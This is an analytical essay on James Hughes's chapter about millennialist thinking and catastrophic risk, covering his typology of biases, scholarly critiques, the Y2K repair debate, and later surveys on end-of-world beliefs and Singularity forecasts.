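# James Hughes on millennialism and the judgement of catastrophic risk

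## What the chapter says about millennialism

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will take its place. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but historians have long used it for similar hopes in other religions and for some political hopes. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, the sociologist James Hughes asked how this expectation affects people's judgement of whether a disaster might end civilisation or the species. He concluded that it distorts both their estimates and their ideas about what to do. The essay is chapter 4 of Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press collection in which most chapters cover a single danger, such as supervolcanoes or artificial intelligence.

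### An insider's essay

Hughes taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut. He was also a leading transhumanist, meaning he favoured using technology to push human lifespans, bodies and minds beyond their present limits. He ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that he and Bostrom founded in 2004, according to IEET's *2022 Progress Report 2023 Plans* (2022). He also ran the affiliated World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998, according to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*. In *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, his write-up of the conference that followed the book's publication, Hughes (2008) introduced Ćirković, the book's other editor, as a new fellow of the institute.

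Hughes, a transhumanist, was examining habits of mind in his own movement, in a book that his colleagues edited. He knew the people and their arguments at first hand and had little reason to caricature them, but he also had reason to want transhumanist ideas to survive the examination. In an abstract of the essay, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he starts from the complaint that people sometimes dismiss talk of technological utopia or ruin as "ungrounded millennial hysteria", and he offers a way to keep the discussion without the hysteria. The essay also reflects his politics. IEET calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that technology and democracy need each other, and Hughes repeatedly complains that millennialists neglect ordinary politics.

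### From handguns to the end of the species

The essay begins with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1987 proposal that people's cultural orientation, such as egalitarian or individualist, shapes how they perceive the risks of technology. Hughes reports that later studies supported Wildavsky, but that most of them dealt with fairly mundane risks: handguns, nuclear power, genetically modified food and radiation from mobile phones. He argues that when the future of the species is at stake, "a different and deeper set of cognitive biases" affects people's judgement. He traces these biases to eschatology, the term for doctrines about how history or the world ends.

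Hughes asserts that step without testing it. The researchers who followed Wildavsky measured attitudes, while Hughes's evidence for the deeper biases comes from the long history of movements whose members expected the end and behaved in recognisable ways. He could still be right. In the next chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on artificial intelligence, remarks that scenarios of human extinction "seem to trigger a different mode of thinking". He had noticed people who would never hurt a child musing that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. But this is also an observation, not an experimental result.

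### Who brings the new age?

Hughes borrows three labels from Christian theology and changes their meaning slightly. They usually concern the timing of Christ's return. An encyclopedia entry, *Millenarianism*, explains that premillennialists expect him to return before the perfect age, and postmillennialists expect him after the faithful have established it. Hughes instead classifies beliefs by how much people contribute to bringing about that age, so he can apply the labels to beliefs that don't involve Christ.

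Premillennialists expect things to get worse until rescue comes from outside. In the Christian version, the Antichrist presides over a period of Tribulations, God takes up the righteous in the Rapture, and Christ finally returns to defeat evil, judge the dead and rule. Believers cannot change the timing or the result and can only save souls before it happens. Hughes's secular example is classical Marxism, which holds that the impersonal workings of capitalism will impoverish everyone, dissolve the old identities and unite the workers of the world. Revolutionaries need only explain the process to the workers and perhaps speed it up.

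Amillennialists believe that the new age has already begun, even if current events suggest otherwise. In Augustine's version, which became the official doctrine of the early Church, the Millennium was the gradual growth of the Kingdom of Heaven in each believer's heart, in a world under the Church's rule. The Church forbade attempts to calculate when it would end. Hughes's secular amillennialists are orthodox Communists outside the Soviet Union and China who saw Stalin's or Mao's regime as a paradise that all humanity would eventually share.

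Post-millennialists think that people have to build the perfect world themselves. Hughes's best example comes from the Pali scriptures about Maitreya, the coming Buddha. In them, humanity recoils from an apocalyptic war and builds a civilisation of billions who live for thousands of years and marry at about five hundred. Wishing trees in the public squares provide whatever anyone needs. A righteous king then dissolves the government and hands the state's property to Maitreya. Hughes's secular example is Marxism-Leninism, which holds that history favours the workers but that they might wander for centuries without a revolutionary vanguard to lead them.

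Marxism has now appeared under all three headings. This is a little odd for a typology, but it makes some sense because the headings classify attitudes to action, and Marxists have disagreed about action. A person's doctrine therefore doesn't determine their type. To classify someone who expects machines to remake the world, one would have to ask what that person thinks anyone can do about it.

### How good is the end?

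Four further definitions complete the scheme. Messianism and millenarianism are, for Hughes, the forms of millennialism in which human agency, magical or revolutionary, is central. Messianic movements gather around a particular leader or group. He mentions the long line of Arab leaders who claimed to be the Mahdi, the Islamic messiah, and the popular image of Mao as a modern Moses on his Long March. Millenarian movements, such as many of the European peasant uprisings of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, count on revolutionary violence to smash the old order and usher in the new. (Most writers treat "millenarianism" and "millennialism" as synonyms, so Hughes's usage can trip up a reader who comes to him from other books.)

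Utopianism is the belief that historical trends lead inevitably to a wonderful outcome, and Hughes includes the Enlightenment story of inevitable progress. He defines apocalypticism as the belief in a coming cataclysm, or even the end of history. Believing that something terrible may happen is not enough, since most millennialists see terrible events as only the prelude to very good ones. Hughes finds few faiths that ever taught an apocalypse in this strict sense. Even in the Norse Ragnarök, where gods and humans are defeated, a few of each survive to live in peace on a new earth. He says the idea of an end with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, and that one such threat after another has emerged since the start of the nuclear age.

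These terms describe positions on two separate questions, how good the end will be and what people can do about it. Utopians and apocalyptics give opposite answers to the first. On the second, premillennialists think people can do next to nothing, post-millennialists think everything depends on human effort, and messianists think it depends on the right leader. It is useful to separate the questions because a person can be cheerful and idle, or terrified and certain that one small group alone can prevent the disaster. Each of the four biases that Hughes goes on to warn against (utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and the messianic tendency) is an extreme answer to one of these questions.

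### What Hughes claims, and what he sets aside

Hughes concludes that millennialist responses are "inevitable" when people contemplate catastrophe, and "not altogether unwelcome". He argues that the promise of a new Zion has moved people with hard lives to act together against long odds, and he counts the African-American civil rights movement among his examples. Some medieval peasant revolts contributed to later reform even though they were defeated. He thinks that millennial anxiety also helped to get computers repaired before the year 2000. He contrasts these cases with the Ghost Dance of the Sioux, whose followers relied on supernatural methods and met disaster. In his reading, movements for utopian change did best when they pursued worldly goals by human means, while millennial expectation gave their members the courage to take part.

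Hughes writes on page 81 that he is asking how millennialism biases people who consider claims about exponential technological change or catastrophic risk, not assessing the accuracy of those claims or the evidence for them. He adds that fear of a civilisation-ending nuclear war, unlike fear of a prophesied supernatural event, rests on a real possibility, and later that a realistic assessment may itself give grounds for great pessimism. He says that dread during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was entirely warranted. His account therefore allows a forecast to have every millennial feature and still be true, which matters when somebody cites the chapter against a forecast.

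This disclaimer creates a problem for Hughes, because calling an estimate biased means saying that it is too high or too low, which requires some idea of what it should be. The problem arises when he discusses American policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He suggests that apocalyptic fears of bioterrorism helped to distort public health priorities. That suggestion depends on his judgement that pandemic influenza and other emerging diseases are likelier and deadlier than a bioterrorist attack. He takes this judgement from public health, since the study of millennialism could not have supplied it.

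### Is the category too wide?

Hughes applies the concept of millennialism to the devotees of Maitreya, several kinds of Marxist, the civil rights movement and forecasts of the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make the future unpredictable. He uses the term so broadly that readers may wonder what he would exclude.

Like Hughes, other scholars have applied the idea of millennialism beyond traditional religion. Ben Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, traces the idea of a secular apocalypse to scholars who watched the rise of communism and Nazism. In 1938 Eric Voegelin argued that such ideologies fed on a desire for perfection that religion no longer satisfied. A decade later Karl Löwith went further, arguing that the modern faith in progress itself came from Jewish and Christian eschatology. In 1957 Norman Cohn ended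 his history of medieval sects by likening them to modern revolutionaries. Scholars of religion have since broadened the concept further. According to CenSAMM's dictionary entry *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), Catherine Wessinger's influential definition includes UFO movements that expect help from extraterrestrials. The sociologist John R. Hall (2022), in *Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*, finds a "strikingly broad range of movements" with ideologies of this kind.

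Hughes's evidence is the range of cultures in which millennialism appears. Chinese peasants followed rebels who claimed to be the next Buddha, and French peasants left their fields to follow would-be John the Baptists. Presumably neither group learned this from the other, but a tendency common to human beings would explain the likeness. If the tendency is that common, it would be strange if software engineers didn't share it.

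The case against is nearly as old. Jones recounts that Judith Shklar objected in 1965 that communism never promised eternal salvation, which she thought essential to millennialism. Hans Blumenberg added a year later that in Christian eschatology the awaited event breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress extrapolates from what is already under way. He also complained that the label discredits modern ideas by associating them with seemingly irrational ones. Jones himself spells out the faulty inference: if a religious apocalyptic tradition influenced a text, the text will contain images of catastrophe; this text contains them; therefore the tradition influenced it. The conclusion doesn't follow because the images could have another source, just as a driveway could be wet from a sprinkler rather than rain. Jones thinks scholars should speak of secular apocalyptic thought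 only where a secular thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts.

This criticism applies only partly to Hughes, who mostly claims a shared impulse, whereas Löwith claimed descent. But his inference is similar. He finds decline, crisis and rescue in two stories and infers a common psychological root, although almost anyone who describes a large change for the better will describe a bad "before" and a good "after". His modern examples would also fare differently under Jones's test. The futurist John Smart passes because he openly compares his forecast of a worldwide human-computer mind with the writings of the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin. The civil rights movement probably passes too, since Hughes's references include a 1950 paper by Martin Luther King on eschatological hope. The roboticist Hans Moravec seems to fail. Hughes quotes his prediction that humans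 who linger on Earth may fall prey to more advanced entities and interprets it as "Tribulations and damnation for the late adopters", though Moravec mentions neither.

Hughes also counts cases that don't fit his opening definition of millennialism, which involves a destroyed world, a perfect successor and a redeemer. The Enlightenment story of progress needs no destruction, and extinction in a nuclear war leaves no perfect successor. He even suggests that long-term apocalypticism is, in a sense, the dominant scientific worldview, because most scientists see no way for intelligent life to outlast the heat death of the universe. But scientists reach that conclusion from thermodynamics, so if it counts as millennialist, being millennialist cannot be a sign of bias.

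A universal impulse also cannot explain differences between people. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* points out that many new religions have no millennial outlook. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who spoke at the same Oxford conference as Hughes, also treats modern fears of catastrophe as heirs to older prophecy in his abstract in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008). But he asks which social conditions make such predictions more or less credible. This seems the better question, and one could answer it by comparing societies.

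Nobody seems to have raised these objections against Hughes's chapter specifically. Seth Baum's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gives the chapter one approving sentence. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) does not discuss it, and Jones criticizes other writers. The breadth of the category may not matter much for Hughes's practical purpose, which is to get people to check their own thinking for particular errors. An unjustified leap to optimism is an error whether or not it has anything in common with a medieval peasant revolt. But calling somebody else's forecast "millennial" in his sense establishes little more than that the forecast concerns a very large change.

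## Checking a forecast or plan for the four biases

Hughes ends his chapter by advising people who worry about catastrophic risks to practise "historically informed cognitive therapy". They should look for the four biases in their own reactions and ask what evidence those reactions lead them to ignore. His advice amounts to five questions, though he doesn't lay it out as a procedure.

1. **What is the forecast, without the story around it?** "Machines will outperform people at every job by 2045" is a forecast. "The far-sighted will join the machines and the rest will perish" is a story about who deserves what.
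2. **What evidence points the other way?** A utopian optimist tends to skip the obstacles and dangers. An apocalyptic pessimist tends to skip the remedies, and the earlier predictions of doom that failed.
3. **What does the forecaster think people can do?** A fatalist says that nothing will change the outcome. Someone with a messianic tendency says that everything depends on one person, group or project, so the only useful thing to do is support it.
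4. **What could politics, regulation and collective action change?** Hughes thinks people with any of the four biases underrate these.
5. **Is the forecaster sorting people into friends and enemies?** Hughes would rather people thought about how to regulate a whole field of technology than about which scientists or firms are the villains.

Only the questions about the forecast and the evidence help determine whether a prediction is true, while the others are about what people do once they believe it.

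### Kurzweil, Moravec and the trend that nothing can stop

Hughes's main example of utopian optimism is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted the Singularity for 2045 by extrapolating from exponential improvement in computer chips, genetics, miniaturisation and telecommunications. Kurzweil expects that trillions of tiny robots will extend people's brains and that people will eventually move their minds into machines. Some people call the story around this forecast the "Techno-rapture". In it, early adopters of life-extending technology survive long enough to merge with the machines, while the rest of humanity may be "left behind".

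Hughes finds the most explicit version of the "left behind" story in Moravec's prediction that advanced machines may prey on humans who linger on Earth. This is a factual claim about competition for resources, and it could be true even though it sounds like damnation. The fourth question is the useful one here. In the passage Hughes quotes, Moravec mentions no law, property right or government that might restrain the winners, and a reader should ask why all such restraints would have disappeared.

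Kurzweil admits that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, but Hughes still finds him uniformly enthusiastic. Kurzweil also insists that his trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes cites Jaron Lanier, Bob Seidensticker and Daniel Wilson, who reply that Kurzweil leaves out technologies that stalled because of design problems or slow adoption. This is a good objection to his method, because leaving out the failures makes trends look more reliable than they are, but it doesn't show that the trends he did include will stall.

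So far it hasn't, and AI was improving quickly in late 2026. But a fast trend can still depend on human decisions, and companies could decide to stop paying for the computers.

Hughes is less reliable on Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the Singularity. He reports that Vinge expected "self-willed" artificial intelligence "by 2023", apparently by adding thirty years to 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) did predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but he then specified that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A reader who relied on Hughes would have judged the forecast wrong in 2024, when several years of Vinge's range remained. Hughes also credits Vinge with coining the idea, but Vinge quotes an earlier remark by John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge's own contribution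 was to make superhuman intelligence the essential part of the idea.

Vinge also does rather well on counter-evidence. He describes what we would see if he were wrong. Individual neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1993 could be ten billion times too weak, and hardware improvements would level off early in the new century. He isn't simply utopian either, since he lists human extinction among the possible outcomes. He comes closest to a bias on human action, because he thinks that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He argues that advances in automation give such a competitive advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A critic who calls him a fatalist would still have to show that countries could agree to hold back and could catch cheats. Vinge also says that people can still influence the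 conditions in which the Singularity begins.

### Bill Joy and the flu genome

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, is Hughes's example of a techno-apocalyptic. In an April 2000 essay for *Wired*, Joy argued that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology posed a new kind of threat because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a gun, an engineered germ can reproduce. He urged the whole world to give up these technologies voluntarily, which he called "relinquishment".

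The point about self-replication is sound, and Hughes doesn't dispute it. The plan for relinquishment is weaker because it has no means of enforcement, so a single determined laboratory could defeat it. Activists used Joy's essay to argue for bans, and the lobby group ETC wanted a government moratorium on nanotechnology, but Joy was reluctant to endorse bans. Hughes's explanation is that Joy and Kurzweil were both entrepreneurs who distrusted regulation.

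Scientists had just reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil, the optimist, and Joy, the pessimist, jointly objected to the publication of its genome (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). Hughes reports that they wanted agreements among scientific organisations and "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses. He takes their alliance as evidence that they had the same picture of the future and disagreed only about whether it would be good.

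Hughes's summary leaves out two points that appear in the extract in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*. Kurzweil and Joy wanted a discussion of the proper role of governments, which doesn't fit well with a general distrust of regulation. They also asked for defences against viruses "natural or human made", but Hughes cuts those words from his quotation. The cut matters because he goes on to complain that fear of terrorists distracted Americans from natural disease.

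There was serious evidence against their pessimism about publication. According to *The Fear of the Known* in American Scientist, every member of an expert biosecurity board thought the benefits of publishing far exceeded the risks. Hughes adds that within about a year a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine. The experts look right so far, although a vaccine can't prove that nobody will ever misuse the genome.

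### Did fear of bioterrorism take money from pandemic preparation?

Hughes thinks it probably did. The Clinton administration and Congress began large bioterrorism programmes in the 1990s, as news emerged of Soviet research on biological weapons. Laurie Garrett and other public health advocates warned that the money would do far more good if spent on detecting and fighting new infectious diseases. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration focused even more on bioterrorism.

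Hughes gives no budget figures. To show that bioterrorism defence took money from infectious disease programmes, he would need to know how much the government would have spent on those programmes without the bioterrorism scare. It might have spent less, since a frightened Congress may approve new money, some of which buys laboratories and vaccines that are useful in any epidemic. He also blames neoconservatives and biotechnology lobbyists along with apocalyptic fear, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

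He then suggests that people have perhaps had too little apocalyptic anxiety about emerging plagues. He thinks Americans feared the wrong thing, but he doesn't object to apocalyptic fear itself. The Covid-19 pandemic has since made his ranking of pandemics above bioterrorism look right, though it can't show that millennial thinking led American officials to rank them differently.

### Y2K

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, gives much better evidence, because countries prepared for it to very different degrees. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s had saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might treat 2000 as 1900. Hughes presents the response as a success for apocalyptic anxiety. He claims that millennial fears helped to motivate the repairs, and that the repairs may well have averted catastrophes.

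Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Australia's official figure was A$12 billion, although the economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, suspects it was too high.

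The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected hundreds of reports of failures, none of which caused serious disruption. A military satellite intelligence system failed shortly after midnight, Greenwich time. A bank problem delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware.

Very little went wrong in the unprepared countries either. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only their critical systems. A quasi-official British group advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. When the date came, computers failed in the courthouses of Naples and Venice, the central court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and about twenty small towns reported problems. These failures were minor and no worse than those on the American list. The International Y2K Cooperation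 Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, compared spending in fifty countries, adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center found no significant difference in outcomes between countries that started early and those that started late. The only Bulgarian failure on the Senate committee's list is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight.

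Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks governments and firms should have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and fixed everything else only if it broke. Defenders of the spending had several replies. One, in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), is that poorer countries relied less on computers and were used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin answers that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries still running software from the 1970s should have suffered the most. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that people abroad were too embarrassed to admit their problems. That could explain why small problems such as a faulty payroll went unreported, but a national power failure would have been hard to hide.

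The best reply is that the late starters learned from the early ones. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that in 1996 people expected to pay one or two dollars to repair each line of code, and that better tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Early on, nobody knew which of the chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations would fail. In late 1998 experts expected 2 or 3 per cent of them to fail, but a year later, after extensive testing, the estimate was 0.001 per cent. Countries that waited could skip most of that work.

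Everyone in this argument was judging their own earlier position. The Senate committee and the Center had both promoted the repairs, and Quiggin had argued in the press in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. But the comparison seems to favour Quiggin on much of the late spending, especially the efforts to get small firms to prepare, since those that did nothing reopened in January with few problems. His case is weaker for the early years, when somebody had to find out where the danger was. Hughes writes that "many analysts" believe the preparations averted potential catastrophes, but the only source he cites for this is the Senate committee. He concedes that the size and cost of the effort "may not have been optimal", which is an understatement if Quiggin is even half right.

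Quiggin attributes the spending to fear of lawsuits rather than apocalyptic anxiety, and thinks few policymakers took the apocalyptic writers seriously. In his account, managers risked nothing by overspending on repairs but could expect to be sued if they did little and something broke. This would explain why the panic was mostly confined to English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. In a December 1999 poll, Ipsos (1999) found that only 2 per cent of Americans with an opinion expected serious, widespread disruption, compared with 10 per cent of Italians and 16 per cent of urban Russians. If apocalyptic fear had driven the spending, one would expect Americans to have been the most worried of the three. But the poll came after the repairs, so Americans may have been calm because they had already paid for them.

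Apocalyptic talk probably did have some influence, so a weak form of Hughes's second claim holds up. Quiggin notes that John Koskinen, who led the American effort, popularised the phrase "the end of the world as we know it". He also thinks the doomsayers made advocates of huge repair programmes look moderate, which let those advocates dismiss as extremists people who preferred to wait.

The five questions would have given mixed results in 1999. The question about counter-evidence would have been valuable. Gartner Group consultants had predicted that 35 per cent of the failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin argues that when no critical system failed in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. But the repair programme would have easily passed the questions about human action and politics, since it was a huge collective effort by people who believed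 they could change the outcome. None of Hughes's questions is about cost, and someone who looks only for neglected collective action will not notice when there is too much of it.

### When the biased answer is correct

For each of his four biases, Hughes gives a case in which a belief looks biased but is still right. Dread was warranted during the Cuban missile crisis, and he says great optimism was understandable when the Cold War ended. People really would be helpless if colliding neutron stars sent a burst of gamma rays towards the Earth, and some individuals, such as Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler, do have a unique role in history. The questions can therefore help people see where to look for evidence, but they aren't a substitute for it. Anyone in October 1962 who discounted their own dread as an apocalyptic reflex would have made their judgement worse.

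Hughes's claim that all four biases lead people to underestimate collective action is weaker. His examples of post-millennialists, who believe that people must build the perfect world themselves, include Christians who campaigned against slavery and alcohol, and Buddhist socialists who held power in Burma from 1948 to 1962. Both groups had utopian hopes and organised on a large scale. Hughes could reply that these movements were not biased, but that would make underestimating collective action part of his definition of bias, and he couldn't also present it as a finding about biased people.

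The claim matches his technoprogressive politics. A libertarian writing the same chapter might have listed excessive faith in government programmes as a fifth bias and used Y2K as the example.

### Doom that people can prevent

Hughes's scheme also has no obvious place for someone who says that disaster is coming unless people act, which the folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls "avertive apocalypticism". Hughes doesn't name this type, though he cites an earlier book by Wojcik on the fatalism of premillennialists, who expect things to get worse until rescue comes from outside. Koskinen is a good example of the avertive type, because he treated a prediction of doom as a reason to prevent it. Shortly after the new year, he said that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as people knew it would end if nobody did any more work.

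Someone who warns of a disaster that action could avert might pass for an apocalyptic pessimist on Hughes's checklist, although they are pessimistic only about what happens if nobody acts. Such an avertive forecast is also unusually hard to check afterwards. If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that the warning worked, and challenging that claim takes a lot of comparative evidence, as it did in the Y2K argument. So anyone checking such a warning should ask in advance what would happen in places that ignore it.

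Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, arrived at much the same type by applying Hughes's list of biases to his own religion in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008). He thinks that few Mormons are apocalyptic pessimists, but that "too many of us" are tempted by fatalism and treat the prophecies of disaster as inevitable. He answers that scripture gives precedent for reading such prophecies as warnings, meant to make people work to prevent the futures they describe. On messianism, he argues that all people should take on the role of Christ and help to save one another.

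This is the use Hughes had in mind, since Cannon was examining his own side and was willing to name its common faults. But Cannon corrects each attitude by appealing to scripture and prophetic teaching, and never asks whether the Millennium is coming. That may be enough for a believer, while someone checking a forecast about machines or viruses has no scripture to appeal to and would have to start with the evidence.

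## Testing the chapter's claims about how people behave

Hughes tests none of his claims about how people behave, but three of them are specific enough for others to test. He thinks beliefs about the end change how people respond to danger. He repeats a suggestion that forecasters expect technology to transform humanity within their own lifetimes. He also predicts violence from people who give particular scientists or firms a role in their story of the end.

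### Do beliefs about the end change how people respond to risk?

The psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied this question in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026). Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. According to Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Billet's team suspected that this approach grouped together people who would react very differently. The team used six pilot studies, with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, to build a 25-item questionnaire. It measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much personal control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad.

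In mid-2025 the researchers gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American adults, after publicly registering their hypothesis and analysis plan. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They randomly assigned each person to read about one of five types of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Such action included spending 10 per cent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

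Nearly a third of the sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. The table pairs each belief with the closest of Hughes's four biases.

| Belief | Nearest bias | Responses that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| The end is near | Apocalyptic pessimism, if the end is also bad | Saw risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | None | Saw risks as more severe |
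| God will cause it | Fatalist passivity | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | The opposite of fatalist passivity | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
| It will be good | Utopian optimism | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

These patterns held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Those are large shares for one set of beliefs, though most of the variation had other sources. StudyFinds's comparison with a figure of less than 6 per cent for conservatism is misleading, because that figure is the share of variation in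 end-of-world beliefs, not in views of risk, that conservatism explained.

Hughes would have expected the result for divine causation, since people who leave the end to God have less reason to try to prevent it. But he would not have expected support for drastic measures against global risks from people who look forward to the end. The researchers found this puzzling too. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet suggested that people who expect a utopia, and a personal role in bringing it about, can bear threats that distress others. This could explain why they tolerate more risk, but it doesn't explain why they would support martial law to reduce it.

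One possible answer is Hughes's own point that people who find ordinary politics too slow may embrace authoritarian leaders who promise quick, decisive action. Someone who welcomes the end of the present order might like the idea of overthrowing the government but care much less about the budget. If so, the result would fit Hughes after all. One could check this by looking at each measure separately. The same ambiguity weakens the result that seems to support him, because a person who opposes martial law is not necessarily passive.

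People who thought the end was near were more willing to act. This counts against Hughes's claim that all four biases make people underrate collective action, at least if expecting the end soon is a sign of bias. But it fits his claim that apocalyptic anxiety can push reluctant institutions to do something useful.

The questionnaire doesn't measure the messianic tendency. The question about personal control comes closest, but a messianic leader's followers might feel that they personally have almost no control.

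The study also cannot show that the beliefs caused the responses. The researchers randomly assigned the type of risk, but they couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs about the end of the world, and some deeper trait might produce both the beliefs and the responses. They also had no correct ratings to compare people's risk ratings with, so they could not tell whether any of the beliefs made people judge risks badly.

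Hughes also says that the millennial impulse is universal, but the survey offers little evidence on this. All its participants were either non-religious or members of an Abrahamic religion, so none followed Maitreya. The non-religious participants were about as likely as the others to think that humans could cause a catastrophe, but they felt that the end was further off and did not look forward to it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that Canadians think about the end in similar ways, but that the researchers tested the link between these beliefs and responses to risk only in the United States.

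Surveys may also exaggerate how much people believe. In an Ipsos poll of May 2012, one person in seven said that the end of the world was near, and 8 per cent said it would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of these people seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay.

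### Giving up or acting

In early 2013, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley had asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia a simpler version of the question. Of these, 54 per cent put the chance that "our existing way of life" would end within a century at 50 per cent or more, and 24 per cent gave an answer that high for the chance that humans would be wiped out (Randle and Eckersley, 2015, *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*).

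Randle and Eckersley compared the people who thought extinction at least as likely as not with everyone else. The first group was more likely to agree that the future looks so grim that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones (60 per cent, against 44 per cent of the rest). But the two groups were almost equally likely to agree that humanity must transform its worldview and way of life (77 and 78 per cent).

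This is weak evidence about action, because agreeing that the world should change requires no sacrifice, and people could agree with every statement on the list. Billet's participants at least had to consider what they might have to give up in order to respond.

People who expected extinction differed most from the rest over whether "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil". Of those who expected extinction, 58 per cent agreed, twice the share among the rest. This supports Hughes's claim that people with apocalyptic beliefs tend to divide the world into friends and enemies. Religion probably explains some of the difference, since a Christian who expects Armageddon would say yes to both questions. Americans were also much more likely to agree than people in the other three countries.

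The high estimates of extinction risk deserve some suspicion. The average answer in Randle and Eckersley's survey was about 25 per cent, but Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. A few very high answers can pull an average well above a median. Randle and Eckersley's scale also went straight from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so nobody could choose 5 per cent. Coleman and colleagues also found that the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before people made preventing extinction the highest priority, so it seems most people can worry about extinction and still treat it as one problem among several.

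### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

Hughes repeats a suggestion that the technology writer Kevin Kelly made in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by moving their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two years matched for every forecaster.

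Maes did not keep the data, so Kelly and a researcher collected predictions of the Singularity instead. Half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everybody lived to 100. Kelly nevertheless proposed a "law" that most favourable predictions about future technology will come true, if at all, while the forecaster is still alive. Hughes writes that "most" predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the forecaster's expected lifespan, but Kelly counted only half. The result also depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045, the year he forecast, so his prediction fits the law if he lives to 100 but not if he dies at 80.

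A better test is to subtract the year in which the forecaster can expect to die from the predicted year. If forecasters choose dates that will save them, the results should cluster just below zero. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect to live to 80 and both predict the Singularity in fifteen years, both predictions fit Kelly's law because they fall within the forecasters' lifetimes. But the 60-year-old would have five years to spare and the 30-year-old thirty-five, so a wish to arrive just in time cannot explain the younger person's date.

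Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the pattern in 95 predictions about AI made before 2015 and found no support for the law, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). But many forecasters did expect AI in 15 to 25 years. Most people under sixty can expect to live another twenty years, so a habit of saying "in about twenty years" could produce a result like Kelly's even if fear of death played no part.

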